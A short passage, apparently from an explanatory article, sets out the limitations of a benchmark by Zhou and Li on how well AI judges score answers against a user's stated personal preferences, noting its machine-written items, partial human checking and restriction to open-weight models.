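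A perfect score may not be possible on this test, because language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the questions. Zhou and Li tested only models with publicly available weights, so the leading commercial models may do better. They also did not train any models on the judges' scores. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because every request made the user's preference clear. A judge that has to recognise one person's idea of a considerate negotiator or a graceful walk will often have less information about what that person wants.
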